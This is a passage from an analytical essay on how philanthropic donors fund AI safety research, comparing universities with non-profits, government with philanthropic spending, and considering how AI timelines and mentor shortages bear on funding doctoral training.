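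When a grant ends, a university normally keeps paying the professor, who can look for other funding, while a non-profit that loses its main donor may have to close. But a university's research centres are less secure than its professors' jobs. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute while the institute still had money to spend.

Finally, some expertise is hard to find outside universities. In its call, Longview sought professors of law, political science and economics, and offered to pay for "course buy-outs", which release them from teaching. Few established scholars would give up tenure for an 18-month project. Buying part of their time is a sensible compromise that gives the donor access to their expertise without building a department.

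### Evidence on output per dollar

There seems to be no study comparing the research output per dollar of universities and non-profits. The closest evidence compares research topics. In the compilation of the field's history that runs to mid-2026, interpretability had about 37 times as many papers as expected from its roughly $1 million in recorded grants, based on the field's average number of papers per dollar.

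That doesn't mean interpretability is 37 times as productive, because AI companies and ordinary university budgets pay for much of the research, and the compilation misses many grants. The paper counts also depend heavily on the search terms. Removing "interpretability" as a standalone term cut the number of matching papers severalfold.

Counting papers would also favour universities, whose researchers need publications for promotion. It would give Epoch AI little credit for its public data, or Redwood for an investigation. It would be fairer to check which of the benchmarks funded through Coefficient's 2024 call other researchers went on to use, since universities and outside organisations won money in that round for similar work. However, only two outside recipients are known, so the sample would be small.

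### If governments already pay

A donor might reasonably leave governments to fund universities. US agencies alone paid for $2.6 billion of academic computer science in fiscal year 2024. A professor who doesn't get a philanthropic grant can apply to these agencies, whereas an independent safety group has fewer other funders to approach.

This argument holds only if governments fund the same research, and mostly they don't. The NSF planned to spend only about $20 million over two years on its programme for safe machine learning. Part of that was Coefficient's money, and many of the projects had little to do with language models. Non-profits outside academia could also apply, so the division between universities and other organisations is less clear than the argument requires.

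American public funding may also shrink. In July 2026 the White House set out a plan to move billions of dollars from universities to AI and individual scientists, according to *Trump to steer billions from universities to AI and individual scientists* (Chow, 2026). Total federal research funding is set to fall in 2027, according to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026). The $5 billion in Kovac's headline is for using AI in science, not for making AI safe.

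In October 2026 the British government announced an extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £100 million for a new laboratory on AI and biosecurity (Hürriyet Daily News, *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The institute mainly tests models before release, but it also makes grants to outside researchers. In June the government had backed labs at Oxford and University College London with £60 million for AI research in general (Saran, 2026, *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*).

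The compilation of the field's history goes further and claims that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Its list of individual grants and programmes shows governments giving more than philanthropists from then on, but over the whole period it includes $415 million from philanthropists and $339 million from governments.

The claim may be right for 2023. That year Britain announced £100 million (about $125 million) for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute, while philanthropists gave about $85 million. But this comparison counts the taskforce's whole budget in the year it was announced. On the same basis, government and philanthropic funding in 2024 are too close to tell which was larger, because Canada, Australia and other countries announced programmes and estimates of philanthropic funding range from $91 million to $196 million.

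Philanthropic funding has since overtaken government funding. Coefficient committed $351 million in 2025 alone, more than the compilation's government total for all years combined. The compilation doesn't show this because it lists only $177 million of Coefficient's grants in total. Some of its government money is also spread over several years, such as Canada's five-year programme, and the British fund for alignment research includes money from companies and philanthropists.

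### How much academics contribute anyway

Another version of the argument is that academics already do a lot of safety research without donors' help. The field-wide tally's estimate that they do as much as the effective altruism movement is based on the large volume of university work on related subjects, such as transparency and robustness.

The tally's own author was far more cautious. A separate model in the same review gave a range of $220,000 to $64 million a year for academia's contribution, and the author settled on about $1 million, or $11 million with the NSF programme. The lower figure counts only academics connected to effective altruism, and the higher one includes others. The author noted that donors already fund most of the university groups that work directly on AI safety, so counting those groups as academia's contribution would count the same money twice.

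As a rough guide, about 3 percent of US federal computer science funding would have to count as AI safety research to match the $85 million that philanthropists gave in 2023, and about 22 percent to match the $566 million of 2025. Including other countries' spending would lower both percentages, but the estimate of equality was much more plausible when philanthropy was small.

Even if it were true, it wouldn't settle whether donors should fund universities. Academics who already work on robustness might need only a modest grant to turn to the risks that donors care about, so funding them could be good value. One objection in the discussion of the tally was that related research can do harm, because techniques that make models easier to steer also make them more useful and so speed up their development. A donor who believed that would care more about which projects to fund than about where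 the researchers work.

### Scarce time and scarce people

Much of the disagreement depends on when transformative AI arrives. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032. If transformative AI comes in 2029, the student's research up to then may still help, but the training will have lost most of its value. If it comes in 2040, the student could have led a lab for years by then.

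Coefficient has one team planning for transformative AI within a few years, while its other AI teams prepare for a range of dates. The head of its AI grantmaking thinks most of the work is worthwhile even if progress is slow. The possibility of later dates is a reason to keep funding doctorates, but the size of the 2026 awards suggests that earlier dates now have more influence on where the money goes.

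Donors and their critics also disagree about whether the field lacks money or people. *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, a call from Coefficient, says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want to see. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* predicts that a lot of philanthropic money will soon arrive and that there are too few organisations to use it. Both conclude that donors should help start new projects. Donors could equally respond by training more people, which would favour universities if there is enough time to train them.

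The main shortage may be of experienced people. In summer 2023 one well-known training programme for safety researchers accepted only about 60 of its 460 applicants. The programme cost less than $1 million, so money was probably not the main limit. According to the tally, good mentors may have been harder to find than good applicants. Professors are experienced mentors, and many do not yet work on AI safety. A non-profit that hires one from a university at $250,000 a year gains a full-time researcher, but the students that professor would have trained must find another supervisor.
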